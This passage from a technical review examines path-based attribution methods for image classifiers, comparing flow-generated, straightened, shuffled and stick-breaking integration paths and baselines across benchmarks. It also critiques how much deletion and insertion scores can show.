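where G bounds the norm of the model's gradient, V the speed and H the norm of the model's Hessian.

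Low model curvature therefore makes the scores less sensitive to errors in the path. But the bound can be very loose, since e^L is about 22,000 for L = 10. It also doesn't apply directly to the ResNet-18 classifiers in the paper's experiments, because their gradients are discontinuous at ReLU boundaries. In those experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared earlier versions of a flow with its final version and found a median correlation above 0.95 between the error in the velocity and the error in the scores.

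Another experiment used Reflow, which retrains a flow on its own pairs of noise and generated images to make its paths straighter. One round of Reflow raised the rank correlation between attributions across three random seeds from 0.66 to 0.88, but lowered the action by only 5%. Each flow produces its own baseline for a photograph, so the attributions may agree more because the baselines are more consistent, rather than because the paths are straighter.

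### The same-endpoint test on CIFAR-10

To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues took the baselines that a flow without Reflow had found and also integrated along the straight line from each one. The number of steps and the evaluation stayed the same:

| Path and baseline | Deletion, black fill | Deletion, blurred fill | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, conventional baseline | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
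| Straight, baseline from the flow | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |
| Learned path, baseline from the flow | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |

Changing the baseline improved all three scores. Adding the bend then made both deletion scores worse and raised the insertion score by 0.0017. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bend has no consistent advantage. This agrees with their theory, in which the ideal path has no bend.

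The differences due to the path are small, and the test covered only a subset of CIFAR-10. In the paper's main benchmark on this dataset, the standard deviation of the deletion score with black fill was about twice its mean, so differences of 0.01 could easily be noise in a small sample. The paths were also nearly straight, so the test can't establish the effect of a strong bend. In the main benchmark they were on average 2.3% longer than the straight line, and a path of that length can stray from the line by at most about 11% of the line's length.

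### Straightening generated paths

Kavak and Wachinger ran the same kind of test on a larger scale. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, 1,480 of pets and 1,020 of flowers, all of which the networks had classified correctly. The networks were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, PVT-v2-B2, which gives six combinations of dataset and network. The full benchmark compares fifteen attribution methods on nine measures:

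- Five measures change pixels and record the model's response. Besides deletion and insertion, they include faithfulness correlation, which compares the summed scores of random sets of pixels with the drop in output when those pixels are removed. Monotonicity correlation and the faithfulness estimate make similar comparisons on groups of pixels sorted by score.
- Three measures check whether the highest scores fall on the object. The flower photographs have no outlines, so these cover only four combinations.
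- The last measure compares the maps for the correct class and a random class. A method that explains the class should give different maps, so a lower similarity is better.

Monotonicity correlation has nothing to do with output-monotone paths, despite its name. It depends only on the finished scores.

The controlled tests use two generators, a flow model called PixelDiT and a diffusion model from OpenAI, whose paths bend more. They remove one component of the method at a time:

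| Version | Baseline | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Noise image recovered from the photograph | From the generator |
| Straightened | The same noise image | Straight |
| Shuffled | Noise image recovered from another photograph | Straight |
| Random | Fresh Gaussian noise, clipped to the pixel range | Straight |

For every combination and measure, a paired t-test compared two versions image by image, with a correction for the number of tests. Each entry below gives the wins, undecided tests and losses of the simpler version, out of 48:

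| Comparison | Flow model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Straightened against generated | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
| Shuffled against straightened | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| Random against generated | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

For the diffusion model, straightening the path improved deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation in all six combinations. On average, deletion fell from 0.156 to 0.137 and insertion rose from 0.320 to 0.334. Some of this gain may be numerical, because with about 100 steps the integration error can be larger on a curved path than on a straight one. Kavak and Wachinger acknowledge that their tests do not separate the effect of a path from that of its approximation.

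For the flow model, the straight line gave more class-specific maps in all six combinations, but the generated path had the better monotonicity correlation in each. Average deletion and insertion scores hardly changed. Kavak and Wachinger stress that 35 of the 48 tests either favoured the straight line or found no difference, but by the same count, 38 either favoured the generated path or found no difference. As they note in their appendix, a test that finds no difference doesn't show that the two versions are equally good. The evidence supports their statement that curved flow paths offer no consistent gain, but not their stronger claim that straightening preserves or improves quality.

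The diffusion model's 33 wins are good evidence about one generator, but the 48 tests are also far from independent because they apply related measures to the same photographs.

### Does the pairing matter?

If the ideal path is straight, the case for transport depends on how it pairs photographs with baselines. The shuffling test breaks up this pairing but keeps the same pool of baselines. In the baseline benchmarks, shuffling lowered the deletion score in all 12 settings, by an average of about 0.01 for both generators. The benefit was less consistent for insertion, which improved significantly in six settings and had inconclusive results in the other six.

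Kavak and Wachinger write that this directly refutes the coupling hypothesis of Zhang and colleagues. It counts against the pairings that these two generators produce, but neither generator is known to produce the optimal pairing, and Zhang and colleagues state that even Reflow does not guarantee it. In a ten-dimensional test with normal distributions, where they could calculate the optimum, the action was 22% above it before Reflow and 0.2% above it afterwards. Shuffling the baselines of a flow after Reflow would be a fairer test of their proposal.

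They also claim less than the word "refutes" suggests. They present least action as one well-defined rule, which depends on the chosen noise distribution and distance measure, and do not claim that it is the best rule for attribution. A user who wants a baseline chosen without reference to the model still has a reason to consider the rule, regardless of benchmark scores, but the experiments give no evidence that the extra computation produces better explanations.

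### Averaging over paths or over baselines

Kavak and Wachinger recommend Expected Gaussian Integrated Gradients, which averages over random noise baselines. The method resembles Expected Gradients but requires no training images. With 16 baselines, it ranked first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two.

The control experiment kept one noise baseline and averaged over 16 stick-breaking paths. For each feature, this method breaks a stick of length 1 into random pieces, one per step, and the length of each piece determines how far the feature moves in that step. A few pieces usually make up most of the length, so each feature covers most of its distance in a few jumps, at times that differ between features. All of these paths are feature-monotone.

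With 1,600 steps for each method, averaging over baselines won 40 of 48 tests, lost one and left seven undecided. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that "path design is overrated". But this comparison doesn't hold the endpoints fixed, because one method uses 16 baselines and the other uses one. Their averages also allow a comparison between stick-breaking paths and a straight line, each with a single noise baseline:

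| Method | Steps | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 100 | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.527 |
| 9 stick-breaking paths, one baseline | 99 | 0.114 | 0.398 | 0.052 | 0.613 |
| 16 stick-breaking paths, one baseline | 1,600 | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 | 0.545 |
| 16 straight lines, 16 baselines | 1,600 | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.400 |

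Sixteen stick-breaking paths give better deletion and insertion scores than one straight line in all six combinations of dataset and network. The paths alone achieve 76% of the deletion improvement that 16 baselines bring, and 63% of the insertion improvement. Some of this improvement comes from using 16 times as many gradients. With roughly equal compute, nine stick-breaking paths still have better average deletion and insertion scores than the straight line, but they do worse on the other seven measures. So changing the path's shape can affect the scores a good deal, and whether it helps depends on the measure.

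### How much insertion and deletion scores can decide

The deletion test follows a path that starts at the photograph and replaces pixels with a fixed colour in batches, so each pixel jumps straight to its final value. Stick-breaking paths also move pixels in jumps at different times, whereas a straight line changes all of them together. This similarity may explain why nine stick-breaking paths scored better than the straight line on deletion and insertion but not on the other measures.

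When the baselines differ, the test can also favour the baseline that matches the colour used to replace the pixels. Kavak and Wachinger replace pixels with the average colour, which avoids favouring a black baseline. For ImageNet, however, this colour is close to mid-grey, which is also the average of their noise baselines, so the test may favour noise instead.

Input × gradient, one of the fifteen methods, gives an idea of the size of this effect. It multiplies each pixel's value by a single gradient. Because pixel values here run from −1 to 1, this amounts to a one-step comparison with mid-grey. It scored better than Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and 100 steps on both deletion (0.199 versus 0.264) and insertion (0.293 versus 0.277). Integrated Gradients with a plain grey baseline would be a better control, but it was not among the fifteen methods.

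The test of 16 baselines against 16 paths has a related weakness. In a linear model the path has no effect, so averaging over 16 stick-breaking paths from a single baseline leaves all the random variation due to that baseline. Averaging over 16 baselines reduces the standard deviation of that variation to a quarter. Averaging over baselines would therefore perform better even if path design were irrelevant.

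A map that hardly depends on the class can also score well on insertion. On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for the correct class and a random one, with a similarity of 0.98, but its average insertion score was 0.154, higher than the 0.137 for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. Zhang and colleagues warn that deletion and insertion scores depend on how the test replaces pixels, and that each measures only one aspect of an explanation.

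Comparisons with fixed endpoints at least avoid the mismatch between baselines, because both paths explain the same change in output.

### Consequences for the conditions

The results count against proximity as a requirement. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a clipped noise baseline is at least about 140 away from any photograph of this size. This is more than 500 times the default distance in UNI, yet noise baselines did very well. An optimal pairing would minimize the average distance between baselines and their photographs, but breaking up the learned pairings improved deletion. However, the benchmark can't show that distant baselines are better than nearby ones, because it included neither UNI nor any other method that keeps its baseline close to the input.

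Weak dependence is not necessary for a good score either. This property conflicts with completeness wherever the output varies within a region, and Expected Gaussian Integrated Gradients with a fixed set of noise baselines lacks it. The plain gradient has weak dependence on ResNet-50, but its insertion score on ImageNet was 0.106, compared with 0.271 for the average over 16 noise baselines.

The experiments support feature monotonicity only indirectly. Generated paths need not be feature-monotone. Straightening makes them so, but it also changes much else about them. Stick-breaking paths and straight lines are both feature-monotone but give different results, so the condition is too weak to identify a good path.

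The experiments do not test output monotonicity or low model curvature, because none of the nine measures records the output or the gradient along the path. So the harm from bent diffusion paths is evidence against those bends, but not for low model curvature.

The question of closeness to realistic data also remains open. Flow and diffusion paths pass through noisy images that resemble neither pure noise nor photographs, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their paths stay on the data manifold. Manifold Integrated Gradients and similar methods, which follow curved paths through an autoencoder's latent space, are a more direct attempt to stay close to realistic data. Kavak and Wachinger did not test these methods, but suggest that future work apply the same sequence of controls to separate the effects of the baseline, the decoder and the curved path.
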